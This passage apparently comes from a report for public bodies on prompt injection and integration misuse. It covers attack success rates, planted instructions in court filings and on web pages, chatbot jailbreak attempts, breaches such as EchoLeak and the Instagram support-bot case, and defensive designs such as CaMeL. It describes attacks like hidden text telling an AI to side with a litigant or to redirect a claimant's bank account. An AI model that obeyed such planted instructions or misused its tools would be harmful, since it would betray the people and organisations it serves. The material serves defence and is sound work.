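| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | Stronger automated attacker tuned to the scenarios | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |

The two companies' results are not directly comparable, because the Claude figures are for the model without its extra protections against injection, while Astra had safeguards switched on for the Gray Swan benchmark.

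OpenAI's very low rates should be read with caution, because its tests use GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it trained Astra to resist. The results show that Astra resists the kind of attack it was trained on. The competition attacks, which were written by people, succeeded more often, at 8.5%, although that is still a large improvement on the 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another weakness of fixed benchmarks, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Results for another of its models, Claude Opus 5, show how much the choice of attacks matters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure in Anthropic's September system card, which covered 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios,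 was 4.8%, most likely because the test had become harder.

The attacker's 56.87% success rate in the coding test is probably too high for most services. The automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios used to test it, and it had 200 attempts at each. Few real attackers would know a service that well, and repeated attempts might get them detected. When Anthropic switched on its probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions, the rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

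Every successful attack in that test was on a request answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a filter that passes requests resembling cyberattacks to that model, and it passed on about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of misuse, but it seems to have made the system easier to hijack. Public bodies should therefore ask suppliers which models might answer a request besides the one named in the contract.

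Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a limited coding test, but a single attack on its control of a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. In Anthropic's September tests, which setting was more resistant depended on the attacks. Fable 5.1 resisted the automated attackers far better in screen control than in coding, but did worse in screen control on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding. None of these tests involved sorting a council's post. As TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes, the percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working service.

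It is also unclear how much the rates would fall with more training. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A supplier that cites the number of attacks it trained on should also be able to say how many kinds there were.

### A hundred attempts at 1%

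If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that resists 99% of prompt injection attacks would probably fail at least once against an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. A single attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

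For a given average success rate, an attacker's chance of at least one success in repeated attempts is lower when some targets are easier than others, because many of the successes fall on the same weak targets. Suppose one service in a hundred follows every injected instruction and the other 99 never follow any. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one service at random and attacks it a hundred times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance is also lower when the attacker repeats much the same attack, since a model that resisted the first version will probably resist the second.

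Attackers who learn from their failures can raise their chance of success again, but the operator can learn from those failures too. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and the failed ones may reveal it early.

An injection that succeeds in one person's case can also succeed in other people's. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could hijack every agent that summarises it. A sentence that claimants shared on a forum could have the same effect in a benefits office.

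The average number of successes is easier to estimate, because it is *np* whether or not the attempts are independent. If 1,000 letters a year contained injected instructions and 1% worked, the office would expect about ten successes a year. Those successes might be spread over the year or all occur in the week after someone describes the attack on a forum.

### Limiting the damage

A low success rate for prompt injection is not the guarantee that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection. David C therefore recommends treating an LLM as "inherently confusable" and using ordinary software to limit what it can do. One simple rule is that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's letter would then have no more power over a case file than the stranger has.

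This rule would stop a letter from changing someone else's bank details, but it would not protect the urgency label, because choosing the label is the assistant's job. An injected instruction could still move one letter up the pile and others down. Staff can correct this if they read every letter soon enough. If the council used the label to decide which letters staff could skip, a successful injection could leave a tenant's eviction notice unopened. David C advises that an LLM may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

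## Prompt injection observed in courts, chatbots and web pages

People have tried prompt injection outside the laboratory in court filings, in questions to a government chatbot and on ordinary web pages. An attempt succeeds only if a model reads the text and follows the instructions in it. Most of the evidence shows only that somebody planted the text or typed the question. The next section covers attacks that have made a model act on other systems.

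### A hidden message to a Connecticut court

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a healthcare company filed a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court with a message hidden in tiny white type on a white background. The chief clerk had refused his request for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond. The message was an instruction to any AI reading the document to agree with him and to treat the clerk's refusal as an error that needed correcting. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

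No software detected the hidden text. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Harris Beach Murtha, explains that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the case on paper. On 31 July he ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about hidden text. The plaintiff then hid text in three more filings: a line of nonsense, a greeting and a link to a SpongeBob video.

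At the hearing, the plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's AI and had added the later messages as a joke. The judge did not believe him about the audit. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the plaintiff argued that only two outcomes were possible. Either the court had no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI would find it and thereby reveal that the court had one. His argument leaves out the most worrying outcome, in which an AI obeys and nobody notices. The audit was also poorly designed, because a ruling in his favour would have looked the same whether an AI had obeyed him or the judge had agreed with him.

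On 6 August the judge withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically. The plaintiff must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office, but his case continues. The sanction stops the method he used, because white text disappears when printed. He objected, correctly, that the court scans paper filings, so faint grey text could still reach a machine.

*Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports the judge's explanation that nobody at the court reviews filings with AI, so the message did not affect any decision. The company's lawyers also received the documents, and it is unclear whether they used AI to read them.

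404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff, so it did not follow the hidden instructions in this one test. When asked afterwards whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT said it had noticed and ignored one. This is weak evidence that it had, because the question could have prompted that answer. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions lawyers' own tests, in which some models pointed out hidden text and others did not.

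### Brazilian courts

Judge Spader found no American decision on this kind of conduct, so he cited one from Brazil, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim for overtime, severance and other pay. An article published by OAB-MT, a state branch of Brazil's bar association, puts the claim at R$842,500.87. The worker's lawyers had hidden text in the petition instructing an AI to contest the claim only superficially and not to challenge the documents.

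Galileu, an AI tool used by the labour courts, processed this petition. AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), a translated statement from the court that developed the tool, explains that Galileu detected the hidden text, alerted the user and excluded the text from its processing. The judge then examined the passage himself before deciding what to do. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the lawyers were fined $16,000.

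Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the lawyers probably wrote the text for an AI that the employer's side might use, and the court's tool may not have been the target. The employer never defended the case, so probably no such AI read the petition. The worker won part of the claim.

Brazilian courts have since reported many more attempts. By June there had been cases in São Paulo and Paraíba as well as Pará (Tavares, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, 2026). In July Galileu detected a hidden prompt in Bahia, and the court there sanctioned the lawyer, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

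The Supreme Court's first prompt injection case came in September. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reported that the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish". Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes, so an AI may not have read this message either. On 1 October Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for a hidden command (Maia, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). The lawyer's client was accused over the attempted coup of 8 January 2023.

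The largest number comes from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by November (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*). This number cannot be converted to a rate without knowing how many filings the court checked. Some of the apparent rise may also come from courts starting to look for hidden commands. The STJ was already using its AI computers to analyse prompt injection in August, according to the minutes of its technology committee (*Ata da Reuniao da Comissao de tecnologia*, 2026).

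These cases show that people with a stake in a decision try to influence the software that may read their documents. None shows that a model followed the injected instructions, but the cases that reach the news are those that someone detected, and a successful injection might leave little trace. A filter on a model's output can block a leaked password or a summary worded like a verdict. But a summary can look impartial and still be contaminated by a hidden instruction, according to *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), technical guidance issued in June by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts. The CNJ also warns that human review can become a formality when courts handle many cases.

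The CNJ therefore recommends checking documents before they reach the model. The software that extracts the text should record each passage's font size, colour, contrast and position, and pass on mainly what a person could see on the page. It should also log suspicious passages for staff to investigate. These checks would have removed the white text in Connecticut, but not an instruction in plain view, such as the tenant's request for urgent treatment in the previous section.

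### 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service reported that its safeguards stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in its two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, in which users asked 26,508 questions. Users typed these attacks directly into the chatbot, so the attacks certainly reached the system, unlike some of those in court filings.

No successes in 508 attempts does not mean that success is impossible. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 508 fail is

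(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁸

With *p* at 1%, this chance is only 0.6%, so the pilots are good evidence that the success rate is below 1%. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance is 60%, so a clean record would not be surprising. The usual limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes the chance 5%, and here it is 0.59%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts and no successes, which gives almost the same answer.

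A success rate of up to 0.6% per attempt could still produce many successes in a large service. If GOV.UK Chat received a million questions a year and the share of attempts stayed the same, it would face about 19,000 attempts. The pilot results are consistent with up to 113 of those succeeding.

The 0.6% limit also depends on some generous assumptions, including that the attempts were independent. If the 508 attempts consisted of 50 different tricks, each tried about ten times with the same result, they would provide little more evidence than 50 attempts, and the limit would rise to 6%.

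Another assumption is that the chatbot stayed the same, but GDS has changed it since the first pilot, which produced about 90% of the questions. If the attempts were divided in the same proportion, only about 51 came in the second pilot, and those alone would support a limit of about 6%.

The most doubtful assumption is that GDS would have noticed a successful jailbreak. Its announcement does not explain how it counted the 508 attempts. If it counted only the questions that the chatbot's jailbreak test flagged and stopped, the count could not have included a success, because a jailbreak that got past the test would have been recorded as an ordinary question.

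Reading a sample of the questions that passed the test would help show how many jailbreaks it missed. GDS reviewed 1,084 questions and answers from the first pilot, but describes this as part of its research on how people used the chatbot. Even if that sample was random and contained no missed jailbreaks, the rate could still be as high as 0.28% (the 95% upper limit under the rule of three), or about 66 of the pilot's 23,838 questions.

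Testers at the Government Digital Service (GDS) had jailbroken GOV.UK Chat before its first pilot. In a November 2024 post, GDS wrote that they had got inappropriate or harmful output from the chatbot, and that it had strengthened the safeguards as a result. It also worked with specialists elsewhere in government, including the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), to follow best practice and keep ahead of common attacks. GDS gave no success rate for this work in the post, and accepted that jailbreaking the chatbot "remains a possibility". The clean record in the pilots is consistent with this, since members of the public may have been less persistent or less skilled than the testers.

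### Instructions planted on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined a much larger sample, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Their program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Reviewers then checked the matches, partly in groups, to exclude pages such as tutorials that only quoted an injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

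Khodayari and colleagues' figures work out to prompt injections on about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000, although they call the practice "widespread". The true rates are probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording. A model that opened pages at random would still rarely encounter an injection.

Another 3,312 injections came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices. The searches used the same kinds of phrase, so the results add examples but do not help to estimate how common injection is. The table shows the apparent purposes of all 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one.

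| Purpose | Injections | Typical request to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI | 8,894 | Produce random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not reuse this page |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | Put a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | Give only positive reviews |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the operator's instructions |

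Much of this prompt injection is part of a dispute between website owners and the companies whose bots collect their pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the injections, while visitors added fewer than 2%, for example through comments. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections tried to steal data.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how well such injections work, in 5,200 trials with 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept the markup that shows its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The markup apparently helps a model distinguish an odd instruction from the main content. A letter-reading assistant that reduces every document to plain text may be removing similar clues.

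Google published a scan of Common Crawl for prompt injections in April 2026, using monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious examples were simple and seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

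The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. This is plausible as AI agents become able to do more, but data from two dates is weak evidence of a trend.

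The security company Forcepoint published a report in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two and noted that neither had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find a page with complete instructions for an AI agent to make a PayPal payment. It also found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

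*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes more serious attempts. It comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. Unit 42 drew on its own web monitoring and focused on malicious sites, so its cases are better evidence of what criminals try than of how often they try it. It identified 22 techniques for hiding or wording an injection.

Unit 42's main example is a scam advert for military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the advert. Some used invisible text, while others used code or several languages, so that if a filter caught one, another might get through. The case is relevant to public services because a fraudster who wants an automated system to approve a claim has much the same aim. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case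 of such an attack working against an ad-checking system in use.

Some instructions to AI systems are benign. Unit 42's article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. Google found website owners asking AI tools to add useful context to their summaries. A filter that blocked every sentence addressed to an AI would block these too, and a department that counted every such sentence as an attack would overestimate the threat.

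### Which services meet such text in normal use

Users of the information chatbot regularly attempt direct prompt injection. The chatbot is unlikely to encounter planted instructions as long as it reads only official guidance, so the web studies provide little evidence about its present risk.

Prompt injection poses little threat to the risk-scoring model, because it does not follow instructions. That would change if the department used an LLM to read a free-text box on the form and passed the LLM's output to the risk-scoring model.

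The letter-reading assistant is the service most like the Brazilian courts' software, and a department that uses one should assume that some letters will contain hidden instructions. Lawyers have risked fines and their reputations to influence a court's AI or an opponent's, and claimants may need the money more and have less to lose. The danger is greatest if the assistant writes summaries, and smaller for tools like DWP's, which would not follow hidden instructions.

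Instructions can reach the casework agent through what a citizen types and through the documents on file. If the agent also reads outside websites, it will read some of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted. In their Common Crawl sample, 2,124 injections were in material that outsiders had posted on other people's platforms, such as job adverts. Some employers also plant instructions in their application forms to catch applicants who use AI. The agent that GDS is piloting for young jobseekers could encounter one of these instructions. If it followed the instruction while helping someone apply, the employer might reject the application, even though nobody had attacked the service.

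## Misuse of integrations: when a model can act on other systems

An integration is a connection that lets a model read from or act on another system, such as email, a case file or a payment service. An attacker who misuses one could send a claimant's medical letter to a stranger or redirect a benefit to the wrong bank account.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about one at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer named the billing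 file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct at first and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. The compiler then had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using.

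Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

Suppose a benefits office gives an AI agent a caseworker's access to every claim. A stranger sends a letter telling the agent to change the bank account on somebody else's claim, and the agent does so. Like the compiler, it has used the office's authority to carry out an outsider's instruction.

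Developers can fix an ordinary confused-deputy vulnerability but cannot completely fix prompt injection. David C therefore warns that a successful injection can do as much harm as giving the attacker direct use of the model's tools. In this office, that harm could extend to every claim.

### Four faults, with and without AI

People often describe any misuse of an integration as prompt injection, but four different faults can cause it, and each needs its own repair.

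| Fault | Example in a benefits office | Would it exist without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Too much privilege | An agent that only needs to change addresses can also change bank accounts | Yes, staff accounts and ordinary programs have the same problem |
| Missing identity check | The system resets a claimant's password for anyone who asks | Yes, a web form could have the same gap |
| Untrusted content reaches a privileged tool | A sentence in a letter makes the agent send a payment | Partly: SQL injection is similar but has a complete fix |
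| Stolen connection credentials | A thief copies the key that the agent uses to log in to the case system | Yes, and the thief need not contact the model at all |

The remedy for excessive privilege is to give each component only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from ASD's ACSC and five other cyber security agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, although the insider's do not. The request contains no hidden text, and a filter for injected instructions would probably not flag it.

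Privileges also tend to grow, and other systems come to rely on them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

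Agents log in to other systems with secret keys or tokens. According to ASD's ACSC, attackers can steal these when organisations protect them poorly, share them between agents or never change them. It also warns against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an agent may keep using an approval that no longer applies.

The faults often occur together. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month of test attacks on two AI assistants that a company's staff used through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The assistants acted through service accounts that had more access than the person asking. The assistants leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data, revealed part of a service account's credentials, and kept access to GitHub, a code-hosting site, after a user had disconnected it. The testers also got one assistant to post a phishing message to all staff.

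### Recorded cases

In the largest known case, attackers took over Instagram accounts in spring 2026 through an AI support assistant that Meta had built to help people who were locked out. The attack did not depend on fooling the model. The assistant sent password reset links to email addresses that did not belong to the account holders. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* dates the attacks from about 17 April to 31 May, when Meta discovered them. Meta counted 20,225 accounts but called this an upper limit, because some of the requests may have been genuine. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gave a higher figure.

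Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), compared such bots to human support staff because attackers can persuade or trick both. Meta gave a different explanation in a letter to the authorities in Maine, writing that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code had left the email address unchecked (quoted in Devitt, 2026, *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*).

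Meta had an interest in defending its AI, but its explanation fits the known facts. If it is right, a model that resisted every injection would still have let the attackers in, and so would an ordinary web form with the same bug. The fix is a check in ordinary code that compares the two addresses. A second login step also seems to have helped. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed on accounts that had one.

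EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, did depend on fooling a model. Copilot can read an organisation's email and documents, and Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that one email from an outsider could make it send internal data out of the organisation without anyone clicking on anything. The attack also got past a Microsoft filter designed to catch injected prompts. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June (Willison, 2025). *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) gave its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reported no evidence that criminals had used it.

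Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack on a customer-service agent. In an article reproduced by mbgsec (2025), one of them, Sharbat, describes emailing instructions to an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and receiving customer records in reply. Sharbat says the attack worked because "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the agent was a replica of one used by the consultancy McKinsey and the records came from a test database, so no real customer lost any data.

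Support chatbots can also send harmful messages to outsiders. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf*, reports that Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, earned more than $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots. Some of the chatbots offered to email a transcript of the conversation but did not properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire could make them send a phishing email from the company's real support address to anyone he chose. Heaton classes this as a missing check on an action, which can be exploited even if the chatbot has no injection flaw. A benefits office would have good reason to worry about this, because claimants are used to following instructions sent from its address.

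None of these cases involved an agent run by a public body. The closest is the Instagram breach, in which attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The faulty system was Meta's, so the case is stronger evidence about the risk of relying on a supplier's account recovery than about government agents. But public bodies buy the same kinds of product, and a department using Copilot in early 2025 would have been exposed to EchoLeak like any other customer.

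### Two rules about what to combine

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that a system becomes vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such a flaw. Suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could leave rather than by making the model harder to fool.

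The routes by which data can leave a system can be easy to overlook. If a letter-reading assistant shows its summaries in a web browser, an instruction hidden in a letter could make it include an image whose web address contains a claimant's details. The browser sends those details to the attacker's server when it loads the image. The assistant needs private data and strangers' letters to do its job, so the defence is to block the route out, for example by displaying summaries as plain text without links or images.

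Willison calls filtering out 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security. Removing one of the three elements works however the attacker words the instruction, but it only prevents data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out could still delete a record or change a bank account.

The rule that David C recommends, which limits a model to the privileges of whoever wrote its input, covers alteration as well. It came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If a model reads text from several people, the safest interpretation is that it may do only what all of them could do:

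allowed actions = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(author 1) ∩ *P*(author 2) ∩ …

Here *P* is the set of actions a person has permission to take, and ∩ means the actions that two sets have in common. A claimant is allowed to change her own address, but her landlord is not allowed to change anything on her claim. Once the agent has read the landlord's letter, it is therefore not allowed to change anything on the claim either.

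Many designers address only the first term, by giving the agent the same access as its user. This prevents one claimant from using the agent to open another's file, but instructions in the landlord's letter could still make the agent misuse the claimant's own access. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out this gap in the booking assistant example in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

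The full rule is safe but would make a single agent nearly useless, because most casework involves reading something from an outsider and then acting on it. Designers can avoid this by having one component read the material and a separate one decide what to do.

### Designs that separate planning from reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can be reliably safe, but they describe six design patterns for agents with a narrower job.

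| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to choose the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside material | Change the details of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for that document |
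| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads that text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a short program, and ordinary software runs it on the outside material | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

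Map-reduce suits the letter-reading assistant. If a separate model reads each letter and can return only a label from a fixed list, someone who sends a letter that contains instructions to the model may get it marked urgent, but they cannot change the label on anyone else's letter. They could get the same result with a believable lie about an eviction.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is an example of code-then-execute. It works roughly as follows:

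1. A privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing from outside, and writes a program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from a document, an isolated model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter controls where information may flow, so it can refuse, for example, to put an account number from a stranger's email into a payment.

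The privileged model finished writing the program before any component opened the document, so an injected instruction cannot add a step to it. The controls in step 4 also address a weakness of simpler plans, in which the steps are safe but the attacker can still supply their details.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL cut the attackers' success rate to nearly zero on AgentDojo, the standard test for such defences, while the agent stayed useful. But they argue that AgentDojo overstates how well any defence based on a fixed plan works, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. For instance, an agent asked to pay a bill from a named file can predict from the request that it will need to read the file and then send the money.

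Li and colleagues therefore built a harder test, with 60 tasks and 560 combinations of a task and an attack. The tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with three or four in AgentDojo. All require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on this test. Some filters did even worse and let the agent complete almost nothing, because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Li and colleagues judged almost all of the ten defences they tested to be either insecure or far too restrictive.

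How much this matters to a public service depends on its tasks. Li and colleagues chose shopping, software projects and everyday errands, and made sure that a fixed plan would fail at every task. Much casework is more repetitive. An office that receives 500 changes of address a week can write the plan once, so CaMeL would probably make an agent only slightly less useful there. The loss would be larger for an agent that handles whatever a citizen brings, which is the kind governments tend to say they want.

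Later designs try to keep the security without fixing the whole plan in advance. *ActGuard* (2026) checks each action just before the agent carries it out. On Li and colleagues' test, it kept successful attacks rare with three models, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without attacks. These are its developers' own results and need to be confirmed in tests by attackers who have studied the defence.

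*ToolFence* (2026) revives Hardy's idea of capabilities. The system issues a permission for a particular action and recipient, such as paying Alice. If a poisoned document then causes the model to try to pay Mallory, the software blocks the payment because no permission for Mallory exists, and the agent returns to paying Alice.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that limits on an agent's actions stopped obvious violations but failed against attacks that misled its reasoning about a task it was allowed to do. For example, if an agent has to decide which of two addresses is current, a false letter can lead it to choose the wrong one without breaking any rule. Some of these defences also tripled the computing needed because they used extra models to supervise the first. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a newer one might resist more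 of these attacks.

### Updating an address

Suppose a claimant called Amira has moved. She signs in, uploads her tenancy agreement and asks a casework agent to update her address from it. Her landlord wrote the agreement and hid an instruction in it for any AI to replace the bank account on the claim with the landlord's own.

Without limits, the agent uses a department-wide account that can change anything on any claim. It reads Amira's request and the agreement in one prompt, then updates her address. If the model follows the hidden line, the agent also changes her bank account details. The log then shows two routine changes by the agent, and Amira finds out when her money does not arrive.

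With limits, the same request takes a different route:

1. The sign-in system confirms who Amira is and gives the agent permission to change one thing, the address on her claim.
2. A planning model reads her request but not the agreement. It plans to extract the address, check it, show it to Amira and save it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the agreement and fills in a house number, street, town and postcode.
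4. Ordinary software checks that the address exists.
5. Amira sees the address and confirms it.
6. The system saves it and notifies her at the email address and phone number it already held.

The hidden line may still fool the second model completely, but that model cannot change a record, and its answer has no field for a bank account. Even if an account number got through, the agent would not have permission to make the change.

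The landlord could try something subtler and make the second model return his office address, so that Amira's post goes to him. The software would accept the address because it exists. Amira would have to catch the error, since she knows her own address.

But if a thief signs in with Amira's stolen password, every step except the last works for the thief. Separating planning from reading does not fix a missing identity check, as the Instagram case suggests. Only the notice sent to her old contact details might alert her, so the department could delay any payment to new details until she has had time to respond.

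The limits can also stop the agent from acting on relevant information. For example, the agreement might show that Amira's rent has gone up, which could affect her benefit. An agent with fewer limits might detect this and start the right process, while the limited one would follow its plan and not act on it. A reasonable compromise is to let the second model also answer yes or no to whether the document mentions a change in rent, and to send every yes to a caseworker.

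### Approval by people

When a person must approve each action, the model only makes suggestions, but misuse is still possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that approval works in theory but warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Some attacks are also invisible to the approver. For example, a hijacked email assistant could encode private data in characters that do not show on the screen, and even a careful reader would send the message.

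Suppose a caseworker approves 200 changes a day and one change in 10,000 is malicious. The caseworker will see a malicious change about once every 50 working days, after thousands that deserved approval. Few people would still be reading closely by then. Now suppose the office asks for approval only when a bank account changes, which happens four times a day, and all the malicious changes are of this kind. Over the same 50 days, the caseworker sees 200 requests, one of them malicious. The number of attacks is the same, but the caseworker gives each request far more attention.

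The person asked to approve a change should also be able to tell whether it is correct. Amira can recognise her own address, but a caseworker who has never met her can check only that it looks like an address. The approval screen should show the old and new values directly from the case system rather than rely on the model's summary, because a hijacked model could describe a change of bank account as a corrected spelling.

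Approval is therefore a useful last check on a few important actions but a weak substitute for limiting what the agent can do. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Changing the bank account on a benefit claim is clearly not such a task, and changing an address probably isn't either, because letters about the claim will go to the new address. The agencies also suggest considering simpler alternatives. A web form with four boxes is enough for a change of address and doesn't require a model to read the tenancy agreement.

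## Model extraction and model theft: what is taken and who loses

Some attackers want the model itself. A fraud gang might want a copy of a risk-scoring model to practise on, and a software company might want a low-cost imitation of a rival's language model. The term "model theft" covers five attacks that differ in what the attacker gets and who loses.

| Attack | What the attacker ends up with | Who loses most |
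|---|---|---|
| Copying behaviour by queries | A model that gives nearly the same answers | The owner, if the answers were worth hiding |
| Recovering parameters by queries | Some or all of the numbers inside the model | The owner, for the same reason |
| Distillation | A new model trained on the old one's answers | The developer, through lost sales |
| Weight theft | The stored file, complete and exact | Whoever paid to train the model |
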